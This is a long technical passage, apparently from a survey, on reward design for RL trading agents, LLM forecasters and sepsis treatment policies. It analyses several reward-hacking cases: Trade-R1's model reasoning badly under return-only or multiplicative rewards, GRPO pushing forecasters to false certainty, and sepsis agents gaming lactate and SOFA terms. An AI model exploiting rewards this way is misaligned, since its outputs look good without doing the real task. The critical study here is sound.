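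The differences are small for such short periods. In 2020–2021, the regret agents earned 2.3 percentage points a year more than the 60/40 portfolio. The Sharpe ratios imply annual volatilities of about 15% for the agents and 12% for the portfolio. If their returns had a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of the difference over two years would be about 3.7 points, which is larger than the difference itself. The regret agents also had a lower Sharpe ratio and a deeper drawdown in those years, so they earned more by taking more risk. Karzanov and colleagues note that the two competing rewards leave out trading costs, which may partly explain why agents trained on them earned less.

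When the team rewarded only the current return, the agents overfitted the training data and found no profitable strategy for later years, although a similar reward did best with PPO in Liu and Yang's study. The regret reward may have done better here because it averages over 14 days. If daily returns are independent, a two-day average is about 2.6 times as noisy as a 14-day average. However, neighbouring 14-day averages share most of the same days.

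### Exact Sharpe ratios and drawdown penalties

The differential Sharpe ratio is only an approximation. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) avoids it by leaving the reward as it is and changing what the agent estimates. Instead of the sum of later rewards, the agent learns their number n, mean m and variance v. When a reward r comes before them, the estimates become

new mean = (nm + r) / (n + 1)

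new variance = nv / (n + 1) + n(r − m)² / (n + 1)²

The Sharpe ratio is calculated from these two numbers. The paper reports better results than existing approaches in a portfolio test. However, its theory starts with environments without randomness. Markets are random, and the paper acknowledges that in random environments the summary of average rewards can differ from the average of the summaries.

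Yerra and Allam also trained a PPO agent on the same 30 stocks, with a penalty on the drawdown D, measured as a fraction of peak wealth:

0.0001 · (change in wealth / starting wealth) − 0.1 · D²

With these settings, a 10% drawdown reduces the agent's reward by 0.001 on every day it lasts. This penalty is 1,000 times the reward for gaining 1% of starting wealth in a day. A policy that maximised this reward would hold almost only cash. The trained agent had a maximum drawdown of 42.5%, compared with 36.7% for holding all the stocks. In March and April 2020 the agent lost 9.8% while holding all the stocks gained 2.5%, and in 2022 it lost 39% while holding them all lost 29%.

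The comparison relies on the same doubtful benchmark, and the drawdown figure comes from a single trained agent. Still, a 42.5% drawdown is large for an agent whose reward was mostly a drawdown penalty. Either training fell far short of the best policy, or the program scales the two terms differently from the printed formula. Checking the drawdown separately would reveal the failure in both cases.

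A mistake in a reward formula can also reverse an incentive. The drawdown reward that Karzanov and colleagues borrowed is the product of two factors, one that rises with the return and (e^α − e^D), where D is the drawdown and α is the permitted drawdown. When D exceeds α, the second factor is negative, so a higher return lowers the reward unless it also reduces the drawdown.

In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025) combine four terms in the reward: annual return, downside risk, return above a benchmark, and return relative to market risk. Their evidence is mostly charts for single stocks. On NVIDIA shares, for example, the agent's profit peaked at 42%, compared with 38% for strategies on a commercial platform. They do not train the same agent on a simpler reward, so the charts cannot show whether the four terms helped. They also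 compare a 36.4% annual return on Broadcom with the S&P 500's historical average rather than with the return from holding Broadcom shares. Searching for the best weights for the four terms also adds to the number of versions tried.

### When the agent's trades move prices

A large order uses up the cheapest offers, so a buyer pays more for the later shares than for the first. Many backtests replace this effect with a flat fee, often 0.1% of the value traded. Abbade and Costa (2026), in *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, compared such a fee with a model in which trades move prices. The model charges half the gap between buying and selling prices, plus an impact cost of

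c · σ · (x / V) · x · P

for an order of x shares at price P. Here V is the average number of shares traded per day, σ is the daily volatility and c is a constant. Doubling the order doubles a flat fee but quadruples the impact cost. Part of the price change also remains after the trade and then fades, halving every five days.

They trained agents on stocks from the NASDAQ-100 index with data from 2010 onwards. In the stock-trading task, the reward was the differential Sharpe ratio minus a penalty for increases in drawdown. Unlike Yerra and Allam's penalty, this one counts a loss once, when it happens, rather than every day until the agent has recovered. In the portfolio task, the reward was the log return. The table gives total returns on later data for PPO and another algorithm, TD3.

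| Task and agent | Flat fee | Price impact |
|---|---|---|
| Stock trading, PPO | 34% | 25% |
| Stock trading, TD3 | 24% | 30% |
| Stock trading, TD3 without tuning | 22% | 18% |
| Portfolio, PPO | 31% | 28% |
| Portfolio, TD3 | 26% | 32% |

In the portfolio task, TD3 was the worst of five algorithms with the flat fee and the best with price impact. The amount the agents traded changed the most. The untuned TD3 stock trader replaced 19% of its portfolio a day and paid $200,000 in daily trading costs with the flat fee, compared with 1% and $8,000 with price impact. PPO's Sharpe ratio fell only slightly, from 1.06 to 1.03, because its volatility fell along with its return.

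Higher costs for large orders can raise an agent's return. Abbade and Costa suggest that training with these costs produces a policy that works better on new data, perhaps because the costs discourage the agent from reacting to every small price movement in training.

The return rankings are less reliable than the change in trading. Abbade and Costa describe one backtest per combination. They did not test agents trained with the flat fee under price impact, which would show directly how much a flat-fee backtest overstates profits. They chose settings by Sharpe ratio on held-out data up to January 2025 and reserved 2025 for the final test. However, the total and annual returns they report imply that the test lasted about 1.6 years, so it probably included some of the data used for tuning. The stock list dates from around 2021, which favours companies that had done well by then.

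### Trade-R1

*Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to read the news and pick stocks. The researchers worried that a model rewarded only for profit would learn from lucky trades and invent reasons for them, so they also scored its reasoning.

The model was Qwen3-8B, which has eight billion parameters. Each day it received a summary of financial news and one of 15 investment styles, such as looking for reliable dividends, then wrote out its reasoning and chose stocks. The market reward r was the portfolio's return over the next ten trading days, minus trading costs and the return of the CSI 300, an index of Chinese shares. Training used GRPO with eight answers per prompt and covered July 2024 to June 2025. A year contains only about 24 non-overlapping ten-day trading periods, although the 15 styles gave the model many more prompts.

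A second language model judged the reasoning. The full input was about 30,000 tokens long, so the program first retrieved the passages most relevant to the chosen stocks. The judge then gave three scores between 0 and 1, for whether

- the evidence supports the reasoning,
- the decision follows from the reasoning,
- the decision fits the evidence.

Their average is the grounding score s. Sun and colleagues tried two ways of combining it with the market reward. The fixed version adds it:

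r + 2s

The dynamic version multiplies, with a different factor for gains and losses:

r · (0.5 + s) if r is positive

r · (2 − s) if r is zero or negative

They also tested simple multiplication, r · s. The table shows the reward each formula gives for a 4% gain or loss (r = 4 or −4) when the reasoning is perfect (s = 1) or worthless (s = 0).

| Reward | Gain, s = 1 | Gain, s = 0 | Loss, s = 1 | Loss, s = 0 |
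|---|---|---|---|---|
| r · s | 4 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| r + 2s | 6 | 4 | −2 | −4 |
| Dynamic | 6 | 2 | −4 | −8 |

With simple multiplication, bad reasoning shrinks the penalty for a losing trade, so a model that can tell from the news that its picks will probably lose gets a higher reward by reasoning badly. In the experiment, its grounding score averaged 0.711 on profitable trades and 0.578 on losing ones. The dynamic formula removes this incentive because a small increase in s always raises the reward by that increase times the absolute value of r. Under this formula, the score on losing trades was 0.966.

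The main test ran from July to October 2025. Sun and colleagues combined the picks from all styles into one portfolio and also tested the models on US shares, which they had not used in training. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of total returns over five seeds, along with average grounding scores.

| Training reward | Chinese return, % | Chinese grounding | US return, % | US grounding |
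|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 32.6 ± 2.6 | 0.90 | 16.9 ± 4.0 | 0.77 |
| Return only | 37.6 ± 1.8 | 0.44 | 12.6 ± 1.2 | 0.66 |
| Fixed, r + 2s | 39.4 ± 1.2 | 0.96 | 11.4 ± 2.8 | 0.76 |
| Dynamic | 37.8 ± 1.7 | 0.97 | 15.3 ± 4.3 | 0.78 |

Training on return alone raised the return on Chinese shares by 5 points and halved the grounding score. That reward did not depend on the quality of the reasoning, and GRPO reinforced every word of an answer whose stocks went up. The grounding score was only monitored in this case, and it revealed a problem that was not visible in the returns. The two combined rewards included the grounding score, so their scores of 0.96 and 0.97 are weaker evidence of sound reasoning. On US shares, the dynamic version's score was almost the same as the untrained model's.

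The gain in Chinese returns is about 3.6 times the standard error across seeds, so training did change the results. But all five seeds used the same four months of trading, which contain only about eight separate ten-day periods. The CSI 300 returned 17.9% in that time with a Sharpe ratio of 3.3, a higher ratio than any trained version achieved.

On US shares, every trained version earned less on average than the untrained model. The dynamic version came closest, falling short by 1.6 points, which is well within the variation between seeds. It beat return-only training by 2.7 points, but that is only about 1.4 standard errors. Sun and colleagues describe this as superior generalisation, but the US results show no benefit from training.

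The paper also offers a proof that the dynamic reward reduces noise. The proof divides the market reward into a part that the reasoning justifies and a random part. According to the proof, a trade that was profitable by pure luck will have a grounding score near 0, so the formula will multiply the profit by 0.5, which reduces its variance to a quarter.

The proof assumes that lucky trades get low scores, but the judge compares only the news, the reasoning and the decision, so a carefully argued pick that makes money by chance can still score high. By the end of training, nearly every answer had a high score. At a score of s = 0.97, the formula multiplies gains by 1.47 and losses by 1.03, so it doesn't reduce the noise in either. GRPO would cancel any factor shared by the whole group anyway.

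The dynamic reward counts gains more than losses at high scores, so it also gives volatile stocks a bonus for zero-mean noise. Suppose one stock always matches the index, and another has a ten-day excess return that is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10%. At s = 0.97, the volatile stock earns an average reward of about 1.8 points and the steady one earns nothing. On Chinese shares, the maximum drawdown was 12.0% with the dynamic version and 10.9% with return-only training. It was also 12.0% with the fixed version, which has no such bonus, so the test does not show whether the bonus made the model take more risk.

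## Forecasting models rewarded by how events turn out

Forecasting is a cleaner test of delayed, noisy rewards than trading is. A model reads a question such as "Will the central bank cut interest rates in June?" and states a probability, and later the event happens or it doesn't. The forecast normally has no effect on the event, and no later decision affects the reward, so the main difficulties are delay and luck. Researchers can also ask thousands of questions on unrelated subjects, whereas a trading agent has only one market history.

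A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. If a model assigns an event a 70% probability and the event doesn't happen, the forecast may have been exactly right, because events with a 70% chance of happening fail to happen three times in ten.

### The Brier score

The usual penalty for a forecast is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950:

Brier score = (p − o)²

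Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so the training reward is the negative of the score. If the true chance is q, the average penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right is luck, which no forecaster can reduce. The second is the forecaster's error, which is zero only when p = q. The table gives the penalties when the true chance is 70%.

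| Stated probability | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Rewarding a model for being right does not favour accurate probabilities. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. If the model receives one point whenever it gives the actual outcome a probability above 50%, forecasts of 51% and 100% both earn 0.7 points on average. If the reward is the probability it gave to the actual outcome, a forecast of 70% earns 0.58 on average and a forecast of 100% earns 0.70, so training pushes the model towards certainty.

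Subtracting the stated probability of the chosen answer from the reward for being right removes the push toward overconfidence. Suppose a model picks "yes" or "no" at random according to its stated probabilities, and earns 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one before the subtraction. If it gives "yes" a 90% chance when the true chance is 70%, "yes" earns 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 on average and "no" earns 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so training lowers the 90%. At 70%, both earn zero on average. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) show in *Narrow Decision Models* that the average REINFORCE update with this reward follows the gradient of the Brier score. When the correct answers are known, they recommend training directly on the Brier score to avoid the noise of sampling. A language model that searches and reasons before it answers still needs reinforcement learning to improve those steps.

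When an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 100% scores better than one who says 70% seven times out of ten. With the significance level and power used earlier for the trading policies, it takes about 73 such questions to show that a forecast of 70% is better than one of 100%, and about 660 to show that it is better than one of 60%.

### Training on 10,000 settled questions

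In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. For each question, they picked a random date while betting was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model saw each question only once, in date order. A second experiment added 100,000 automatically generated questions. The test set contained 1,265 later questions.

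During training, an answer without a readable probability received a reward of −1, the same as being certain of the wrong result, so the model could not avoid a bad score by leaving out the probability. In the test, such an answer scored 0.25, the same as an answer of 50%.

Ordinary GRPO made the model overconfident because it divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the true chance is 70%, the reward is based on the Brier score, and the group has two answers, one saying 70% and the other 100%. With the division, the 100% answer has an advantage of +1 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't, which averages +0.4, so training favors it. Without the division, its advantages are +0.045 and −0.255, which average −0.045, so training discourages it. The division removes the size of the gap between the two scores and keeps only which answer came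 closer to the outcome.

Turtel and colleagues tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation of rewards, and also ReMax, an algorithm that subtracts a learned baseline. With ordinary GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%, but the model sometimes switched to Chinese in mid-sentence or wrote gibberish. They then added penalties for foreign-language text, nonsense and missing explanations.

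The table gives the test results. Both trained versions used the larger question set. To measure calibration error, the team sorted the forecasts into ten groups by probability and compared each group's average forecast with how often its events happened.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
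| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The model trained with ReMax was significantly more accurate than o1, which is probably 10 to 100 times as large. Combining seven forecasts may explain part of its lead, since it scored 0.199 after training on the 10,000 real questions alone. If Polymarket prices were the true probabilities, training would have reduced the model's typical error from about 25 percentage points to about 20.

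The team also simulated a one-share bet on every test question. ReMax earned $52 on a total cost of $433, while o1 earned $39. Nearly all of ReMax's profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%, so a model's forecasts can be less accurate than the market overall and still contain information that the market price lacks. The simulation assumes every bet costs one cent more than the last quoted price, which may understate the cost when few people are trading.

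### Training on questions that are still open

Turtel and colleagues knew the answers before training began. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, trained models on questions that nobody could answer yet. Their system repeats the following cycle every day:

1. At 20:00, collect 500 questions that should be settled the next day, such as whether the temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range.
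2. Have the model search the web and state a probability, four times for each question, and store these attempts.
3. At 20:30 the next day, look up the results and add the negative Brier score to each stored attempt.
4. Update the model on the completed attempts with GRPO.

Over five days of observation, the system discarded about 36% of the questions because no answer was available at the scheduled time. At that rate, eight days of training would use about 2,600 settled questions. Discarding questions can cause systematic error if the delay is related to the result. For example, if an agency publishes bad figures late, the model will train mostly on good ones.

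Han and colleagues trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters for eight consecutive days. They then tested the original models and every daily version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy generally rose from one day's version to the next, while the Brier score and calibration error fell. Since every version answered the same questions, easier questions on later days cannot explain the gains. But the models could read betting sites, so they may partly have learned to look up the market's forecast.

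This system works well when answers arrive within a day, but with longer waits, each update would use attempts from an outdated version of the model.

Training on outcomes can also change how much a model searches. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) reports that a 35-billion-parameter model went from 3.8 to 2.25 searches per attempt, while its accuracy rose and its calibration error fell by 31%.

### Market prices as the reward

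Designers can avoid waiting for the outcome by rewarding a model for matching the betting price on the day of the forecast. If a bet that pays a dollar when the event happens sells for 70 cents, the implied chance is about 70%. Rewards based on that price are also much less noisy than rewards based on a result of 0 or 1.

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how much this noise matters, using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. Levy treated each answer as a percentage chance and drew a random yes or no from it. One model trained on the true answers, a second on the random results, and a third only on giving its answer in the right format. The second model ended closer to the first in one run and closer to the third in another run with different random draws.

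Levy then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the prices of 512 heavily traded Polymarket questions. Its forecasts were closer to the market's than those of Claude Sonnet 3.5, a much larger model. This is good evidence that a small model can learn to imitate the market, but not that it predicts events better, because Levy used market prices both to train the model and to evaluate it.

Market prices can be systematically wrong because of thin trading, herding and bettors' mistakes. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang et al., 2026) mentions these problems and describes the choice between results and prices as a trade-off between variance and bias. Suppose a type of event has a true chance of 70% and the market always prices it at 75%. The average of N results has a standard error of √(0.21/N), which falls to 5 percentage points, the same size as the market's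 error, at N = 84. The price is usually the better guide when there are fewer similar questions than that, and the average result is usually better when there are more. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a simulated market.

Training only on prices also makes it hard for a model to beat them, so Lee and colleagues recommend using both prices and results. For instance, a target halfway between the price and the result halves the market's bias and cuts the variance from the result to a quarter. They also suggest scoring a forecast against a later price, which reflects news that has arrived since. This resembles a temporal-difference target and works for questions that are not settled yet.

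### Grading the research instead of the forecast

A third option is to reward good research. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) split each attempt into stages, and the model ends each stage by summarising its evidence and stating its current probability. A second language model, which is not told how the event turned out, grades every stage on its searches, use of evidence, reasoning, probability estimates and record-keeping. Grades range from 0 to 1, except that a serious error, such as an invented fact, scores −1.

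The table gives Brier scores for a 35-billion-parameter model on 126 Polymarket questions and 229 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark. The second row includes the staged summaries and supervised training on example attempts. The next two rows add training on the grades.

| Forecaster | Polymarket questions | ForecastBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.221 | 0.198 |
| Summaries and examples | 0.162 | 0.192 |
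| Grades added, PPO | 0.147 | 0.151 |
| Grades added, GRPO | 0.160 | 0.176 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.153 | 0.199 |
| Market price | 0.134 | – |

Most of the improvement on the Polymarket questions came before the model trained on any grades, while most of the improvement on ForecastBench came from the grades. The Polymarket ranking is uncertain because it is based on only 126 questions. Turtel and colleagues report a 95% interval of about ±0.012 for 1,265 questions, which would be roughly ±0.04 for 126. Comparing forecasters on the same questions narrows the interval somewhat. Without the staged summaries or the examples, the model received one grade for the whole attempt. In that setup, PPO made its Polymarket forecasts worse than the untrained model's, but GRPO improved them.

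The main objection is that a grader may reward plausible research over accurate forecasts, as with the process reward models and trading-rationale scores in earlier sections. A forecast of 55% might earn a high grade for its balanced list of arguments even when the evidence supports 90%. Han and colleagues criticise an earlier forecaster, trained on grades, for this gap between reward and objective. Chai and colleagues prove that grading each stage reduces the variance of the gradient without changing its average direction, but only if the grade equals the expected final reward given the work so far. A grader that gave extra credit for long lists of sources would break that condition.

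Their motivating evidence comes from 150 attempts at 30 open questions, in which attempts with reasoning errors were right about as often as attempts without them. They conclude that bad reasoning cannot be detected from results. But if those errors hardly affect accuracy, training a model to avoid them may not improve its forecasts much. Thirty questions are too few to settle this, and the researchers did not train the same model on results for comparison.

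### False certainty, lucky arguments and leaked answers

The Brier score barely penalises a model for rounding small probabilities down to zero. For an event with a 2% chance, a forecast of 0% scores only 0.0004 worse on average than a forecast of 2%. The reasoning from one of Turtel and colleagues' models described an outcome as "almost zero", but its final answer was 0.000. A logarithmic score would give an infinite penalty if an event forecast at 0% happened, though one such question could then dominate a whole batch. Training on the same questions repeatedly makes false certainty worse, because a model that has memorised a result scores best by answering 0% or 100%. Turtel and colleagues saw severe overfitting when they did this.

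Extreme forecasts are sometimes justified. In 45% of Chai and colleagues' Polymarket questions, market prices implied a chance above 80% for one side, and that side won 95% of the time. Designers therefore need to check a model's calibration as well as how often it makes extreme forecasts.

Outcome rewards can also reinforce bad arguments, as return-only training did in *Trade-R1*. Lee and colleagues point out that bad reasoning seldom produces the right answer to a mathematics problem but can easily do so for a yes-or-no question. Such luck averages out over many similar questions, but some events, such as presidential elections, happen too rarely for that. Xu and colleagues warn that training on single results can teach a model to rationalise what happened instead of weighing what was known beforehand. A reward based on how often similar events happened might help, though that frequency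 would still be noisy when there are few such events.

Leaked answers make a forecaster look better than it is, and they can enter in several ways:

- The language model may have read about the event in its original training data.
- A search may return an article with the wrong date.
- The choice of questions may give the answer away. If a dataset from 2025 contains only settled questions, the answer to "Will this minister resign before 2030?" is always yes.

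Turtel and colleagues dated all test forecasts after the last training question was settled, kept only test questions that were due to close by the time they built the dataset, and used another model to flag headlines that leaked information about the outcome. They describe these checks only for the test set, so leaks in the training headlines may have trained the model to rely too heavily on headlines.

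Lee and colleagues propose a way to train a model on past events whose results it already knows. Designers would write realistic news reports leading to the opposite result and mix these invented cases with real ones, so that the model has to use the reports instead of its memory. FutureWorld avoids the problem during training because the model makes its forecasts before the results exist.

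## Treatment policies learned from hospital records

Researchers can use past prices to calculate what any portfolio would have earned, but a hospital record shows only the outcome of the treatment the patient received. Researchers who train treatment policies on these records therefore have to estimate how patients would have done on treatments or doses that their doctors did not choose.

Most of this work concerns sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors in intensive care give these patients fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and may adjust the doses every few hours. Whether a patient survives becomes clear only weeks later, and it also depends on the patient's age, other illnesses and the infection itself. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) calls the effect of treatment on an individual sepsis patient largely unknowable,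 although treatment strongly affects outcomes on average.

### Three ways to reward a treatment

The simplest design rewards survival alone. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, trained a policy on 17,083 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC-III, a database from a Boston hospital. Every four hours, for up to 72 hours, the policy chose one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The only reward came at the end:

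+100 if the patient was alive after 90 days, −100 if not

With γ = 0.99, discounting over a full stay of 18 steps still leaves the final reward at 84% of its full value when viewed from the first decision, so discounting hardly matters. Learning is difficult because up to 18 decisions share one noisy result.

A second design adds earlier signs of recovery. The SOFA score rates the failure of six organ systems from 0 to 4 each, so it runs from 0 to 24, and higher is worse. Lactate in the blood tends to rise when tissues lack oxygen. Liventsev, Härmä and Petković (2021), in *Towards Effective Patient Simulators*, give a reward that combines the two, on top of the final reward for survival:

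C₀ · [1 if SOFA is unchanged and above 0] + C₁ · (SOFAₜ₊₁ − SOFAₜ) + C₂ · tanh(lactateₜ₊₁ − lactateₜ)

The constants have to be negative for improvement to earn reward. The tanh function limits the effect of any one change to between −1 and 1, but it also lets the agent gain reward from changes that cancel out. With C₂ = −1, a single rise of 3 units in lactate gives a reward of about −1.0, while three falls of 1 unit each give 0.76, or about 2.3 in total. The agent has then gained about 1.3 even though the patient's lactate is back where it started, much like the bicycle agent that earned reward by riding in circles.

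Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment with deep reinforcement learning*, warn that such indicators reflect short-term effects, which may not correlate with survival. They add two measurements that predicted death in their data and infer the reward weights from doctors' decisions. These weights show what doctors seem to aim for, which may differ from what saves patients.

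A third design uses a model that predicts the patient's probability of death, pₜ, at each step. The reward is the fall in the log odds:

ln[pₜ / (1 − pₜ)] − ln[pₜ₊₁ / (1 − pₜ₊₁)]

Without discounting, the intermediate predictions cancel, so the total reward depends only on the first and last predictions. Unless designers add a reward for the actual outcome, the agent learns to lower the predicted risk at the end of the recording, even if that prediction is wrong. Log odds can also give different rewards for equal reductions in the risk of death. Lowering the risk from 2% to 1% gives a reward of 0.70, and lowering it from 50% to 33.3% gives 0.69, although the second change saves about 17 times as many patients. Rewarding the fall in the probability itself would avoid this.

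### What the SOFA score adds

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Vital Signs in Patients With Traumatic Brain Injury*, combined the SOFA score with survival. They used records of 2,745 patients, divided the first 72 hours into two-hour steps, and set the reward to

−0.3 · (SOFAₜ₊₁ − SOFAₜ) before the last step

+50 for survival to 28 days or −50 for death, at the last step

Suppose a patient's score goes from 8 to 10, then to 9 and 6. The step rewards are −0.6, +0.3 and +0.9, which add up to 0.3 × (8 − 6) = 0.6 because the scores in between cancel. Even a fall from the worst possible score to the best adds only 0.3 × 24 = 7.2 points, while the rewards for survival and death differ by 100 points.

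With the study's discount factor of 0.99, the intermediate scores do not cancel completely. The total becomes 0.3 times the difference between the first score and a weighted average of all later scores, with about 70% of the weight on the last. It still cannot exceed 7.2 points. The gap between survival and death also shrinks, to about 70 points when discounted to the first of 36 steps.

Seven points is small compared with the penalty for a death, but reasonable treatments also differ only slightly. Ignoring discounting, one more survivor per 100 patients raises the average return by 1 point. A policy that lowers the average final SOFA score by 4 points raises it by 1.2, so training would favor that policy even if one more patient per 100 died.

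Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged would remove this preference. Its potential would be −0.3 times the SOFA score and would have to be set to zero at the end, which adds 0.3 times the final score to the last reward. The total shaping reward would then depend only on the patient's condition on arrival. Zhang and colleagues' formula omits this final correction and does not discount the new score within each step. The potential must also depend only on the agent's state, and their state includes many of the measurements behind the SOFA score but not the score itself.

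The score has another weakness when the agent controls vasopressors. Its circulation component rises with the dose of these drugs, so the agent can improve the score by lowering the dose, even if the patient is no better off.

### Estimating results from patients who match

To estimate how a new policy would perform, researchers give more weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the policy would have. In importance sampling, a patient's weight is a product over all steps:

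w = product of [new policy's probability of the dose given / doctors' probability of that dose]

The estimate is the average of each patient's return multiplied by the weight w. If a policy always gives a drug that doctors gave half the time, then after one decision w is 2 for patients who received the drug and 0 for those who didn't. After 18 decisions, only patients who received the drug every time have a nonzero weight, about one in 262,000 if doctors decided independently at each step. Even if doctors agreed with the policy 80% of the time at every step, only about 300 of 17,083 patients would match it throughout.

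The effective sample size expresses how much information remains:

(sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

If 99 patients have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the hundred provide about as much information as four equally weighted patients. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), which evaluates policies for preventing blood clots after a stroke, reports an effective sample size of 94 from 44,894 patients. The largest weight was nearly 10¹⁵. If the estimated probabilities of the doctors' choices were right, weights would average 1 and one that large would almost never occur, so the estimates were probably badly wrong for some patients.

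Several refinements reduce the variance. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, which introduces some bias. Doubly robust methods start from a model's prediction and use the weights only to correct its errors. For a single decision, the estimate is

predicted value of the policy + w · (actual reward − predicted reward)

If the model is good, the corrections are small. But *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points out that the accuracy of these corrections still depends on the effective sample size. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) tests four such methods on sepsis records and considers them all unreliable for that task.

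### Estimates that look too good

Komorowski and colleagues used weighted importance sampling on 79,073 admissions from other hospitals to estimate a value of 84.5 for the AI Clinician's policy and 56.9 for the doctors'. A survivor with a full stay of 18 steps has a discounted return of 84.3, and survivors with shorter stays have slightly higher returns. A policy with a value of 84.5 could therefore have only a few deaths per 100 patients, whereas 16.4% of these patients died in hospital.

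The middle half of the estimates from resampled data ranged from 84.3 to 87.7. A single survivor's return is close to the lower limit after 18 steps and close to the upper limit after 14 steps (87.8), so a few survivors may have received most of the weight in the estimates. The study also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the policy's, but those patients may have been easier to treat.

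*A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise in optimal treatment of sepsis* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports an estimated survival rate of 97.8% for its learned policy, compared with 83.3% for doctors. If that estimate is right, changing only the doses of fluids and vasopressors would prevent about 87% of deaths.

Zhang and colleagues applied Wu and colleagues' algorithm to patients with brain injuries and estimated 88.0% survival under the learned policy and 81.1% under doctors. About 83% of the patients actually survived, which is outside the 95% interval for the doctors' estimate (80.4% to 81.8%). The estimated returns were 29.0 for the policy and 27.1 for the doctors. If the SOFA rewards were similar for both, this difference would amount to two or three more survivors per 100 patients, not the seven suggested by the survival estimates. The study converts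 returns to survival rates using a curve fitted to past patients, which may mostly reflect how ill those patients were.

### When sicker patients get more treatment

Even a very large effective sample would not remove confounding, which arises when something missing from the records affects both the treatment and the outcome. For example, 200 patients might look identical in the records, although doctors at the bedside can see that half are severely ill.

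| Group | Given the drug | Death rate with drug | Death rate without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mildly ill | 20 | 8% | 10% |
| 100 severely ill | 80 | 40% | 50% |
| All 200, as recorded | 100 | 33.6% | 18% |

The drug prevents a fifth of deaths in each group, but an agent trained on the records learns to withhold it. Importance sampling gives the same wrong answer because it also compares patients who look alike in the records but actually differ.

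In *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy*, Bologheanu, Kapral and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to treat sepsis patients and rewarded it when patients survived intensive care. The agent withheld corticosteroids on 62% of patient days, compared with 52% for doctors. The researchers expected this bias in their policy. Doctors tend to reserve these drugs for sicker patients, so the drugs are associated with death in the records.

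The brain-injury study is especially prone to confounding by patients' underlying health, because its actions are the patients' measured temperature and blood pressure, not the treatments that doctors used to change them. Patients with normal readings are often healthier to begin with, so the policy may only have learned which readings survivors tend to have. It chose the same temperature range in about 93% of decisions and the same blood-pressure range in about 95%, based on the published counts.

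### Simulators with miracle cures

Some researchers train a network to predict how patients respond to treatment, then train the agent on simulated patients. *Sepsis World Model* (2019) introduced such a simulator, based on MIMIC records. Liventsev and colleagues report that some treatments appeared only a few times in its data, always with a good outcome. In the simulator, these treatments guaranteed success, although they could be dangerous in reality.

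Chance alone will make some useless treatments look like cures. About 81% of Komorowski and colleagues' MIMIC patients survived 90 days, so if five typical patients receive a useless treatment, there is a 35% chance that all five survive. An agent that searches thousands of combinations of patient state and dose will find many of these chance successes. Komorowski and colleagues excluded transitions seen fewer than five times, which helps but still leaves small samples.

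Parbhoo, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models*, predict from similar patients where there are many and rely more on a simpler model where there are few. This can make predictions for rare cases less erratic, but it cannot supply missing evidence about a rare treatment. Researchers still train agents in learned simulators. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) built one from 20,092 intensive-care stays, and its language-model agent consults the simulator in training and when choosing treatments. If the agent had learned to exploit the simulator's errors, testing it in the same simulator would repeat those errors.

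### When to start vasopressin

Doctors usually treat septic shock, a severe form of sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure, with norepinephrine first and may later add a second drug, vasopressin. In the largest recent sepsis study of this kind, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy called OVISS to decide each hour only whether to start vasopressin. They used 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals for training and 10,217 from 227 other US hospitals for external tests.

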